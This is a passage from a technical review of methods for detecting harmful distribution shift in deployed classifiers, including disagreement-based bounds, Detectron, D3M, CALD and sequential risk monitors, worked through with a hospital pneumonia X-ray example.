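Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use critics to put an upper limit on the classifier's target error. The disagreement discrepancy of a critic h is its disagreement rate with the classifier f on the target minus its disagreement rate with f on the source. The bound adds the largest discrepancy that any available critic achieves to the source error:

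R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + max over h of [ Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f) ]

This resembles Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which also compares disagreement rates between source and target. Their distance takes the maximum over all pairs of classifiers, which Marchant and colleagues describe as intractable to compute. Here, one classifier in each pair is always the deployed one, so the user only has to search for the other.

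The assumption is easier to see if the true labels are treated as another critic. The classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labels, so the discrepancy for this critic is R_Q(f) − R_P(f), the malignancy of the shift. The bound holds if this discrepancy is no greater than the largest one among the other critics. Verifying this assumption requires target labels.

The earlier example with the lung patch shows how the bound works. The classifier predicts pneumonia whenever it finds a patch. Patches appear in 60% of images at Hospital A and 78% at Hospital B, and there are only four possible critics:

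| Critic | Disagreement at A | Disagreement at B | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule as the classifier | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Opposite rule | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always predicts pneumonia | 40% | 22% | −18 points |
| Never predicts pneumonia | 60% | 78% | +18 points |

The error at Hospital A is 20%, so the bound for Hospital B is 38%. This is much tighter than the older bound of 80.25%, and it doesn't require an estimate of the joint error λ. It holds under both earlier assumptions, since the true error is 22.25% under covariate shift and 14% under label shift. It would fail in the extreme case mentioned earlier, where the classifier gets every image wrong.

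The bound can't show that a shift reduces the classifier's error. A critic identical to the classifier has a discrepancy of zero, so the largest discrepancy is never negative and the bound never falls below the source error. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, criticise bounds of this type for being sensitive to harmless shifts.

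They also prove that, for two classes, the largest discrepancy equals the total variation distance between the source and target inputs, minus a term that reflects how limited the critics are. In the patch example, the four rules are the only possible ones, so the critics aren't limited and the largest discrepancy equals the total variation distance of 0.18. With very flexible critics, the method therefore becomes an ordinary measure of shift. Very simple critics give a lower bound, but it is less plausible that one of them has a discrepancy as large as that of the true labels.

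### A flaw in the training losses

Marchant and colleagues asked whether a critic that minimises the training losses also maximises disagreement discrepancy. They call a loss Bayes consistent if a sequence of critics that approaches the best possible loss also approaches the best possible discrepancy. They prove that neither Detectron's disagreement loss nor Rosenfeld and Garg's has this property in general when combined with cross-entropy.

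A single input is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the input has probability p in the source and q in the target. A critic that contradicts the deployed classifier on this input adds q to the target disagreement and p to the source disagreement. The ideal critic should therefore contradict the classifier whenever q is greater than p.

Detectron's loss, with α set to 1 for simplicity, leads to a different rule. For K classes, the total loss is lowest when the critic gives class y a probability of p/(p + q) and divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 classes. For example, with ten classes and an input four times as common in the target as in the source, the best critic gives class y a probability of 20% and each other class about 8.9%. The other classes have a combined probability of 80%, but y is still the most probable single class, so the critic's final prediction agrees with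 the classifier's.

Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the score for class y with the average score of the others. The same calculation gives it a milder version of the problem:

| Number of classes | How many times as common in the target an input must be before the best critic contradicts the classifier: ideal | Detectron's loss | Rosenfeld and Garg's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
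| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 2.0 |

Both losses give the right answer with two classes, as in the pneumonia example, but with many classes the critic misses disagreement. The measured discrepancy is then too small, which makes the error bound too low and causes Detectron to miss harmful shifts.

Marchant and colleagues propose a new disagreement loss to pair with cross-entropy and prove that the combination is consistent. On a wide range of image benchmarks, the new loss yielded a larger discrepancy than the older losses in almost 80% of scenarios. It was also more robust to adversarially chosen target data and increased the power of a Detectron-style test.

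They acknowledge that the proof is limited, since Bayes consistency describes critics with unlimited flexibility and unlimited data, not a particular network trained on a finite dataset. The repair improves the search for disagreement but doesn't strengthen the link between disagreement and harm, and a critic that searches more thoroughly may also find more to contradict under a benign shift.

### D3M: sampling disagreement instead of training it

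Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid Detectron's need for training data and repeated fine-tuning. It replaces the search for a critic with random draws from the classifier's own uncertainty:

1. Train a network whose last layer outputs a bell curve for each logit instead of a single value. Its prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
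2. Draw a batch of held-out source inputs. For each input, draw a set of logits, convert them to probabilities, and draw a label from those probabilities.
3. Do this 5,000 times for the batch. Each time, measure how often the drawn labels contradict the network's predictions, and keep the highest of the 5,000 disagreement rates.
4. Repeat with 1,000 source batches to learn which maximum rates are normal.
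5. Find the maximum rate for a new batch of the same size in the same way, and raise an alarm if it lies in the top 10% of the normal range.

Nguyen and colleagues drew both logits and labels as a compromise, because they found that predictions taken directly from the drawn logits mostly agreed with the network, leaving little disagreement to measure.

The compromise makes D3M respond largely to falling average confidence, so it can miss a shift that leaves the network confidently wrong. D3M draws the label for each input independently, and except on Camelyon17, the experiments used the probabilities without rescaling. The chance that a drawn label contradicts the network's prediction is then one minus the network's confidence in that prediction. If that chance is 10% for each of 50 images at Hospital A, the highest of 5,000 disagreement rates is typically about 28%. If the chance rises to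 20% at Hospital B, the highest rate is typically about 42%.

#### When harm and disagreement coincide

Nguyen and colleagues count any rise in error as deterioration. They define a shift as deteriorating in the sense of disagreement if some critic has low error on the source data but disagrees with the classifier more often on the target data than on the source data.

Under covariate shift, if the classifier's performance really deteriorates and the critics include the true labelling rule, this kind of disagreement must occur. The true rule can serve as the critic because it makes no mistakes on the source and disagrees with the classifier wherever the classifier is wrong.

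A hospital would need the reverse claim, that disagreement implies deterioration, before treating an alarm as proof of harm. The paper derives this claim by assuming that the total variation distance between source and target is at most κ and that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate. These assumptions conflict whenever there is a shift. A disagreement rate is the probability of a set of inputs, so it can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ, but the second assumption requires a rise of at least 2κ. The theory therefore supports using disagreement as a warning but doesn't establish that disagreement implies harm.

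The guarantee against false alarms also covers only shifts under which no accurate critic disagrees more than before. This condition is stricter than unchanged accuracy. For example, the earlier classifier that relied on lung patches could have kept its accuracy at Hospital B, but the critic that relied on scanner marks would still have disagreed with it.

A weak classifier can also cause the test to miss a shift. Suppose the deployed classifier errs on 10% of source inputs and the critics may do the same. A critic can then err on a different 10% and disagree with the classifier on up to 20% of source inputs. If another critic's disagreement rises from 5% on the source to 18% on the target, a test that compares maximum rates could miss the change because the source maximum is already 20%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the idealised test detects shift little better than chance,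 and recommend starting with a more accurate classifier.

#### Detection rates on small batches

The benchmark tests used three harmful shifts: heart disease patients from different hospitals, the new CIFAR-10.1 photographs, and the Camelyon17 images of lymph node tissue from another hospital. These are the shares of batches that set off an alarm:

| Method | Heart disease, 10 inputs | 50 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
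|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Entropy of several networks | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

The CIFAR-10.1 results are the best evidence for using disagreement to detect harmful shift. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that a domain classifier given 50 of them almost never detected a change, but Detectron did 83% of the time. The entropy test, which needs no model trained to disagree, reached 68%, so much of Detectron's advantage may come from using the classifier's uncertainty.

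D3M was less stable than Detectron. On 50 heart disease patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. The averages include only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on fresh source data. A hospital could run that check itself, since it requires no target data, but it could not choose settings the same way, because Nguyen and colleagues chose them partly for their detection rate on the known harmful shifts.

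With 200 inputs, D3M detected all three shifts in at least 99% of cases. The alarm rate was higher because there was more evidence, not because the shifts were more harmful. P-values in ordinary shift tests depend on sample size in the same way.

#### Hospital data

All three benchmark shifts were harmful, so they can't show whether D3M ignores benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model used about 900 features, such as laboratory results and diagnoses, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days.

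In one experiment, the model was trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, grouped into half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M had a lower false alarm rate than the other methods. In another, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and a growing share of the test patients was replaced with people over 85. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the shift.

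This is encouraging, but the two shifts differ in size as well as in harm. Moving from young adults to people over 85 is a drastic change, and the death rate rose from 0.8% to 7.8%. Even a model that predicted survival for everyone would have fallen from 99.2% accuracy to 92.2%. An ordinary shift test with a high enough threshold could also flag the large shift and not the small one. A harder test would pair a large benign shift with a small harmful one.

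### CALD: reading the cost of disagreement

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) comes closer to such a test, because *When to Trust a PFN* evaluates it on an explicit mix of benign and harmful shifts. CALD monitors prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are trained once on millions of synthetic tables. A PFN takes a new labelled table and some unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training, so the user has no task-specific network to retrain as a critic.

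CALD instead briefly alters the PFN's decoder, the final part that turns internal features into predictions:

1. Set aside some labelled source rows as an anchor set.
2. Take a batch of 128 unlabelled rows and record the PFN's predictions for them.
3. Fine-tune the decoder for 50 steps. Reward correct labels on the anchor rows and, using Detectron's loss, contradictions of the recorded predictions on the batch.
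4. Record the final loss on the anchor rows, then restore the original decoder.
5. Do this for 50 source batches to establish a normal range, and then for each new batch.
6. Raise an alarm if a new batch's anchor loss falls in the lowest 5% of that range.

A low anchor loss is the warning sign. If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, the decoder can't easily reverse its predictions on the new rows without making those on the anchors worse, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows lie elsewhere in the model's feature space, the decoder can reverse its predictions on them while still improving on the anchors.

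Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss and g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss. For a small learning rate η, one step changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η‖g_a‖² − η⟨g_a, g_e⟩

The last term is the inner product, which is negative when the two goals conflict and close to zero when they don't interact. Suppose η is 0.001, ‖g_a‖² is 4, and the inner product is −3 for a familiar batch and 0 for a shifted batch. Each step then lowers the anchor loss by 0.001 with the familiar batch and 0.004 with the shifted one. Over 50 steps with constant gradients, the loss would fall by 0.05 and 0.2, respectively.

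The paper proves that the anchor loss is lower on average for a shifted batch if the batch's features are close enough to orthogonal to those of the anchors. The researchers estimated this condition on ten benchmarks, and it held on none of them. They then measured the conflict between the gradients directly and found the predicted difference on nine of the ten. This is good empirical evidence for the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't guarantee detection on these data. Even where its condition holds, the theorem is only about detecting a shift and doesn't establish whether accuracy has fallen.

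A separate result limits false alarms to about 7% of batches when there is no shift, given 50 source batches and a 5% threshold. This guarantee requires the user to fix all settings in advance. For the main results, the researchers chose a learning rate for each combination of dataset and model, based partly on its behaviour on known shifted data, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average and false alarm rates close to the limit.

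### Alarms compared with harm

The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. Seven datasets were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or text that other models had converted into numerical features. They compared CALD with 15 existing detectors, including the scores and two-sample tests from earlier sections. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven datasets with benign shifts and seven with harmful ones.

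Their main table gives the rate of correct silence for benign shifts and the rate of correct alarms for harmful ones. Here, every entry is the share of batches with an alarm, which makes it easier to compare alarms with the change in accuracy:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbour | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
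| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 36% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 22% | 23% | 22% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 45% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables income | −3.1 | 47% | 14% | 77% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA faces | −4.5 | 37% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 3% |
| **Average, benign** | | 55% | 70% | 86% | 53% | 43% |
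| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 97% | 100% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 96% | 97% | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 74% | 66% | 99% | 71% | 71% |
| PACS | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average, harmful** | | 95% | 88% | 86% | 77% | 95% |

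Nearest-neighbour distance raised alarms on 86% of batches on average, whether the shift was benign or harmful. Its high detection rate on harmful shifts is therefore little evidence that it can identify harm. On Adult Income, where the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, all three of the older scores in the table raised an alarm on every batch, while CALD raised none.

On other benign shifts, CALD was no better than the detectors it was meant to improve on. It nearly always raised false alarms on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, whichever PFN it monitored. With TabPFN, it flagged 92% of the Diabetes Readmission batches, where accuracy had risen, but only 19% of the Camelyon17 batches, where accuracy had fallen by almost nine points.

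The paper concludes that CALD balances detecting harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms better than any other detector. The averages for TabICL support this, since CALD detected as many harmful shifts as softmax confidence with fewer false alarms. But this advantage depends on one dataset, Adult Income. Without it, softmax confidence raised alarms on 48% of benign batches and CALD on 50%.

For TabPFN, the claim is doubtful even with Adult Income. GradOrth, an older gradient-based detector, had an average alarm rate of 76% on harmful shifts and 36% on benign ones, compared with 77% and 53% for CALD. The paper often cites the better of CALD's two results for each dataset, but a user would have to choose between them without knowing the outcome. The researchers think TabICL did better because its decoder is about ten times as large, which gives fine-tuning more freedom to separate subtle groups.

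When CALD correctly raises no alarm, the reason may also have little to do with the shift being harmless. In four combinations of dataset and PFN, all with benign shifts, the anchor loss was usually higher on the shifted data than on the source data, the opposite of the predicted direction. CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is unusually low, so it tends not to raise one in these cases even though the loss has changed.

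The comparison leaves out Detectron and D3M, which the researchers consider unsuited to PFNs. It therefore doesn't show whether CALD is better than other methods based on disagreement.

### A dividing line that moves with the sample size

The 4.8-point threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. With N rows from each distribution and a 5% error rate, a fall in accuracy counts as real if it exceeds √(ln 20 / N), which is 4.8 points for the 1,280 rows in the experiments. The threshold doesn't represent a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

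Changing the number of rows would change which shifts count as harmful, even with the same models and shifts. With 12,800 rows, the threshold for harm would drop to 1.5 points. If the measured changes stayed the same, Credit Default, Folktables, Bank Marketing and CelebA would all count as harmful. CALD's alarms on Bank Marketing would be successes, and its near-total lack of alarms on CelebA with TabICL would be a failure. With only 320 rows, the threshold would rise to 9.7 points, and the shifts in CivilComments and Camelyon17 would count as benign.

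A hospital should base its threshold for a harmful shift on the consequences of errors, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do in their definition. The 14 shifts are useful whatever threshold it chooses, because the paper reports the change in accuracy for each one.

### An alarm is not a measurement

CALD with TabICL raised alarms on 99% of the CivilComments batches and all of the Covertype batches. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points on CivilComments and 83.5 points on Covertype, but an operator who sees only the alarm can't tell the smaller drop from the larger one.

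The researchers also tested whether the anchor loss itself carries more information. In the Waterbirds data, they gradually increased the share of birds photographed against an unusual background, which lowered the model's accuracy. CALD's AUROC for separating the shifted batches from source batches rose steadily from 0.5 to 1. It rose in the same way when they rotated the class boundary in a synthetic two-feature example. But the shift grew along with the harm, so a detector that responded only to the size of the shift could produce the same curves.

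To check this in the synthetic example, the researchers moved the data along the class boundary, which changed the inputs without making the classification harder. CALD's detection stayed near chance for a move of 0.7 standard deviations, but it flagged moves of 2.1 and 7.1. CALD could therefore distinguish harm from novelty only when the harmless change was small. To convert its anchor loss into points of lost accuracy, a user would need labelled examples of similar shifts, as with the regressions on distance in the previous section.

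Even as a yes-or-no warning, CALD's usefulness depends on how often shifts are harmful. Half of the benchmark's 14 shifts were harmful. Based on the averages for TabICL, CALD would raise about 48 correct alarms and 21 false ones on 100 shifted batches with that mix. If only 10 of the 100 were harmful, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 38 false ones.

False alarms could do damage if operators respond by automatically adapting the model. The researchers tried a version of TabPFN designed to withstand drift. All seven harmful shifts remained harmful, and accuracy fell measurably on PACS, CIFAR-10.1 and Waterbirds. The researchers suggest running a detector before any such adaptation, partly to catch cases where the adaptation causes the damage.

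## Monitoring a data stream with few, late or estimated labels

Hospital B receives X-rays every day and wants to know as soon as its classifier has become too inaccurate. Running one of the earlier batch tests every evening would let false alarms add up over the days, as they did over the 32 KS tests. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and uses only that day's images, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days without any shift is 79%.

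Testing all the images collected so far, instead of one day's, slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of zeros and ones with a true average of 0.6, and recalculated an ordinary lower confidence limit with a 10% error rate as each stream grew to 1,000 values. At any single sample size, the limit was above 0.6 in no more than about 10% of streams, but the share of streams in which it had been above 0.6 at least once quickly passed 10%.

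The hospital could use the Bonferroni correction again and divide its 5% among all future days. If day 1 gets half of it, day 2 a quarter and so on, day 10 gets only 0.005%. The limits then stop getting tighter, because each day's stricter level cancels the benefit of the new data. Dividing the 5% in proportion to 1/day² avoids this, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the resulting limits were still much looser than those of a method designed for repeated checks.

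### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. The hospital can therefore check the interval after every new label and stop at any time.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* gives a simple formula for bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the interval can be half as wide. After t labels, the measured average loss is then within

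0.85 · √( (ln ln 2t + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / t )

of the true average, for all t at once, with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 5%, the margins are about 50% wider than those of a comparable interval for a single check:

| Labels | Margin for a single check | Margin valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 20.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |

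### An alarm for higher loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test for a harmful shift directly:

1. Choose a loss and a tolerance.
2. From labelled source data, calculate an upper bound on the source risk.
3. As target labels arrive, update a lower bound on the running target risk, which is the average risk over all target cases so far.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

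A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. This holds for any kind of shift, including one that keeps changing, as long as the loss is bounded, the cases are independent and the confidence sequence allows the average to drift, as the formula above does.

Suppose the classifier gets 80 of Hospital A's 1,000 labelled images wrong, an error of 8%. A standard bound for a single check adds 3.9 points, so the upper bound is 11.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the hospital raises an alarm when the lower bound for Hospital B passes 16.9%. If the measured error at Hospital B matches the true error, the number of labels needed is:

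| True error at Hospital B | Rise in error | Labels before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 points | 640 |
| 20% | 12 points | 4,500 |
| 18% | 10 points | 35,000 |
| 15% | 7 points | No alarm expected |

The last shift is harmful by the hospital's own definition, but more labels from Hospital B won't reveal it, because 15% is below the alarm threshold. The hospital needs a more precise estimate of the source risk. It could label more source images or use bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses and are therefore tighter when errors are rare. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, such bounds added only about 2.5 points with 1,000 source cases. The method also works with a fixed limit. If the hospital decides that the error rate must stay below 13%, it doesn't need a bound on the source risk, and it would detect an error rate of 15% after about 11,000 labels.

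### Small harms take long to confirm

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* proves a general version of this pattern. When the old average loss is known and the new one is higher by Δ, the expected detection delay is at most proportional to

σ² · (ln(1/Δ) + ln(1/α)) / Δ²

where σ² is the variance of the new losses. The logarithms change slowly, so the delay grows roughly as the inverse square of the rise, which the paper's simulations confirm. A rise of one point takes about 100 times as long to detect as a rise of ten. With a tolerance, the distance that matters is the one between the new error and the alarm line. In the table, that distance is 2.6 times as large for an error of 25% as for 20%, and the alarm comes about seven times sooner.

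A running average delays the alarm further when the shift starts late. Suppose the classifier's error is 8% on Hospital B's first 5,000 labelled images and then jumps to 25%. The low early error holds the average down, so the alarm comes about 8,500 labels after the jump instead of 640.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The backward method instead compares two confidence sequences, one running forwards from the first case and the other backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. For harmful shifts, it checks only whether the recent loss is higher. If there were enough cases before the change to estimate the old loss well, the bound on the method's expected detection delay doesn't keep growing with the length of the period before the change.

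Both remedies weaken the guarantee by allowing occasional false alarms. With α = 0.001, the backward method's first false alarm comes after at least about 500 steps on average. A hospital that labels 50 images a day and counts each as a step would reach 500 steps in ten days, so it would need a much smaller α, which would lengthen the detection delay.

### Which shifts set off the alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on shifts whose harm was known. In one simulation, two classes formed overlapping clouds, and class 1 made up 25% of the source. The best possible classifier for that source has an error of about 12.7%. Its error falls as class 1 becomes rarer and rises as class 1 becomes more common, and the increase exceeds the researchers' tolerance of 5 percentage points when class 1 reaches about 44%. They tried shares from 10% to 90%, with up to 2,000 labelled target cases and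 250 repetitions. The more harmful the shift, the fewer labels the monitor needed to detect it. In another simulation, the share of class 1 rose in steps from 25% to 85%, and the monitor consistently detected the harm.

They also ran the monitor on altered images:

- A small network read handwritten digits with motion blur, a zigzag line or a sideways shift, and the tolerance was 10 points. Only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest change. Five retrained networks gave the same result.
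- A classifier that returns sets of plausible labels received CIFAR-10 photographs with three strengths of fog. The loss was 1 if the set left out the correct label, and the tolerance was 5 points. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. Fog did less harm when the researchers made the sets larger.

In these results, the monitor raised no alarm for visible shifts that did little damage, though an ordinary shift test would probably have flagged them. It could do this because it had the correct labels. A lack of alarms is weaker evidence than an alarm, since the shift may be benign or there may be too few labels to confirm the harm.

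### Betting against an unchanged distribution

A conformal test martingale also checks a stream continuously, but it tests whether the distribution has changed at all. Each new case gets a score for how well it fits, such as how highly the classifier ranked the correct label. The score's rank among all scores so far gives a p-value. If the distribution hasn't changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

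The next step is to bet that small p-values will be too common. One simple rule starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) for each p-value. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Without a shift, the average factor is exactly 1, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row would raise it from 1 to 39, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 20.

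Podkopaev and Ramdas applied a more flexible version to their two overlapping classes:

- When the shift was present from the start, the test didn't detect it, because every case came from the same shifted distribution.
- When 100 ordinary cases came before a sudden shift that raised the error by over ten points, only a small fraction of the 50 runs detected it.
- A slow benign drift and a slow harmful one produced similar results.

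They also warn that the capital can fall again after a while, as the shifted data become the "new normal".

In 2025 Prinster and colleagues proposed weighted conformal test martingales, which adapt to mild covariate shift and raise an alarm for more severe changes. The weights work as they do in importance weighting. If Hospital B has twice as many older patients as Hospital A, older patients count more when the test ranks a new score, so the change in age alone doesn't produce small p-values.

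This removes one source of unnecessary alarms, but adapting to a shift doesn't show that the shift is benign. In the earlier example, a classifier's error rose from 8% to 14% because Hospital B's patients were older. With exact weights, the test would treat that rise as expected, even though the hospital might find the extra errors unacceptable. A hospital with labels would still need to track the loss itself.

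### Replacing labels with an error estimator

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor for use without target labels. They train a second model on labelled source data to estimate how large the first model's error will be on each input. Putting these estimates straight into the monitor would require them to be accurate. The researchers instead ask only whether the second model can separate large errors from small ones:

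1. On fresh labelled source data, try many pairs of thresholds, one for the true error and one for the estimated error.
2. Keep the pairs for which at most 20% of the flagged inputs (those above the threshold for estimated error) are false flags, meaning that their true error is small.
3. Of these, choose the pair that flags the largest share of the large errors.
4. In use, count the flagged inputs, subtract the rate of false flags found on the source, and apply a confidence sequence to the result.
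5. Raise an alarm if the lower bound is higher than the source rate of correctly flagged large errors, plus a margin and the tolerance.

The false alarm guarantee assumes that false flags don't become more common after the shift. In about half of the researchers' experiments, the rate of false flags did rise, though often by less than one percentage point.

A shift can break the error estimator as well as the classifier. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 source images have large errors, and the estimator flags 72 of them along with 18 other images. Leaving out the statistical margins, three shifts would look like this:

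| Per 1,000 images | Source | Estimator still works | Estimator flags too many | Estimator misses new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, large error | 72 | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| Flagged, small error | 18 | 18 | 90 | 18 |
| All flagged | 90 | 162 | 162 | 90 |
| Monitor's estimate (all flagged − 18) | 72 | 144 | 144 | 72 |
| Result | | Correct alarm | False alarm | Missed harm |

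The monitor observes only the number flagged, so it can't tell the first two shifts apart. The second shift violates the assumption about false flags. The guarantee holds under the third, which satisfies that assumption, but the monitor still misses a doubling of large errors. Concept shift can cause this because the estimator was trained on the old labels. No monitor without labels can avoid such failures under every shift, as the identifiability theorem implies.

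In the main experiments, the researchers removed some groups from the training data of four tabular datasets and gradually brought them back during use. The calibrated monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The version that used the estimates directly detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Calibration helped even though the estimators were weak, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in true errors.

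However, each version had its own definition of harm. Of 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful under the calibrated version's definition, which was based on how common large errors were. Only 1,218 were harmful under the other version's definition, which was based on average error. A hospital that cares about average error can't assume the 83% applies to it.

The shifts closest to real use came from US census data. The researchers trained models to predict income in one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The calibrated monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 people after the shift began, and 2% of its alarms were false. The uncalibrated version detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

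Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron on health survey data. With the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts and their monitor detected 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of theirs. Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 taken before any shift began. It is calibrated on source batches, which should keep that rate low, so the comparison may partly reflect how the researchers set it up.

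### Correcting many predicted labels with a few true ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (PPRM), published in 2026, is a compromise between these two approaches. A second model labels a large number of inputs, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. The estimate of the risk is

η · (predicted loss on unlabelled data) + (true loss on labelled data) − η · (predicted loss on labelled data)

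The predicted loss is the loss the classifier would have if the second model's labels were correct, and η sets how much the estimate relies on those labels. Suppose η is 1, and the second model's labels imply an error of 18% on 1,500 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 labelled X-rays, they imply an error of 15%, but the true error is 22%. The second model's labels understate the error on the labelled X-rays by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 18 + 7 = 25%.

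If the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, the estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is. A bad model can make the estimate noisier, so PPRM uses past data to adjust η, giving the predictions more weight when the predicted losses track the true ones. It then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, with the same kind of guarantee.

If each step has one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the predicted and true losses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the best η is 0.75. This cuts the variance of each step's estimate by 60%, but it also widens the estimate's possible range from between 0 and 1 to between −0.75 and 1.75, which the confidence sequence has to allow for. The paper's analysis shows that PPRM is faster only when the fall in variance outweighs the effect of the wider range.

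The researchers used these numbers of inputs in two main tests. In the first, the noise in CIFAR-10 photographs gradually increased, and a larger network supplied predicted labels. In the second, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it, and other language models supplied the labels.

| Test | Harm passes the tolerance | PPRM's alarm | Alarm from true labels alone |
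|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

PPRM modestly shortened the delay, by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, so it needed 40 and 30 fewer true labels. A better second model helped more. With the adaptive η, the average alarm for the question test came at step 509 when Qwen2.5-VL-3B supplied the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. On the photographs, a label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test.

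The researchers allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital that allowed only a 5% chance would wait longer for an alarm with either method.

### Comparing the monitors

| Monitor | Target labels needed | What limits false alarms | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | A random sample | Independent cases and a bounded loss | 200 steps (photographs), 250 (questions), at one label per step |
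| PPRM | A smaller random sample, plus unlabelled inputs | The same | 160 steps (photographs), 220 (questions) |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | False flags no more common than in the source | About 430 people (census data), with about half of harmful shifts missed |
| Conformal test martingale | One for each case it scores, with the scores used here | Nothing, if any change counts as a correct alarm | Often no detection, unless the drift was sharp |

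The first two delays are measured from when the running risk passes the tolerance, but the census delay is measured from when the shift begins, so it isn't directly comparable to them. None of the guarantees in the table limits how long a monitor can take to detect a harmful shift.

If a hospital can get even one random label a day, the first two monitors have a clear advantage, because their guarantees don't depend on the kind of shift. The label-free monitor is more useful as an early warning, which the hospital could follow up by labelling a random sample.

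### Late, costly and distorted labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works with labels that arrive late or in batches, but waiting for them delays detection. If Hospital B labels 20 images a day, the 640 labels needed to detect an error of 25% take 32 days to collect. If each diagnosis takes a further 30 days to confirm, the alarm comes after about two months. An error of 20% would take more than eight months to detect.

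Late labels can also be misleading if some kinds arrive sooner than others. Suppose a laboratory confirms pneumonia within two days, but the hospital records a patient as healthy only after a month without symptoms. The first labels after a shift would then come almost entirely from sick patients. If the classifier is less accurate on sick patients than on healthy ones, the monitor could raise an alarm when the classifier's overall accuracy has not changed. The hospital can avoid this by waiting until all the labels for a given week's patients are due.

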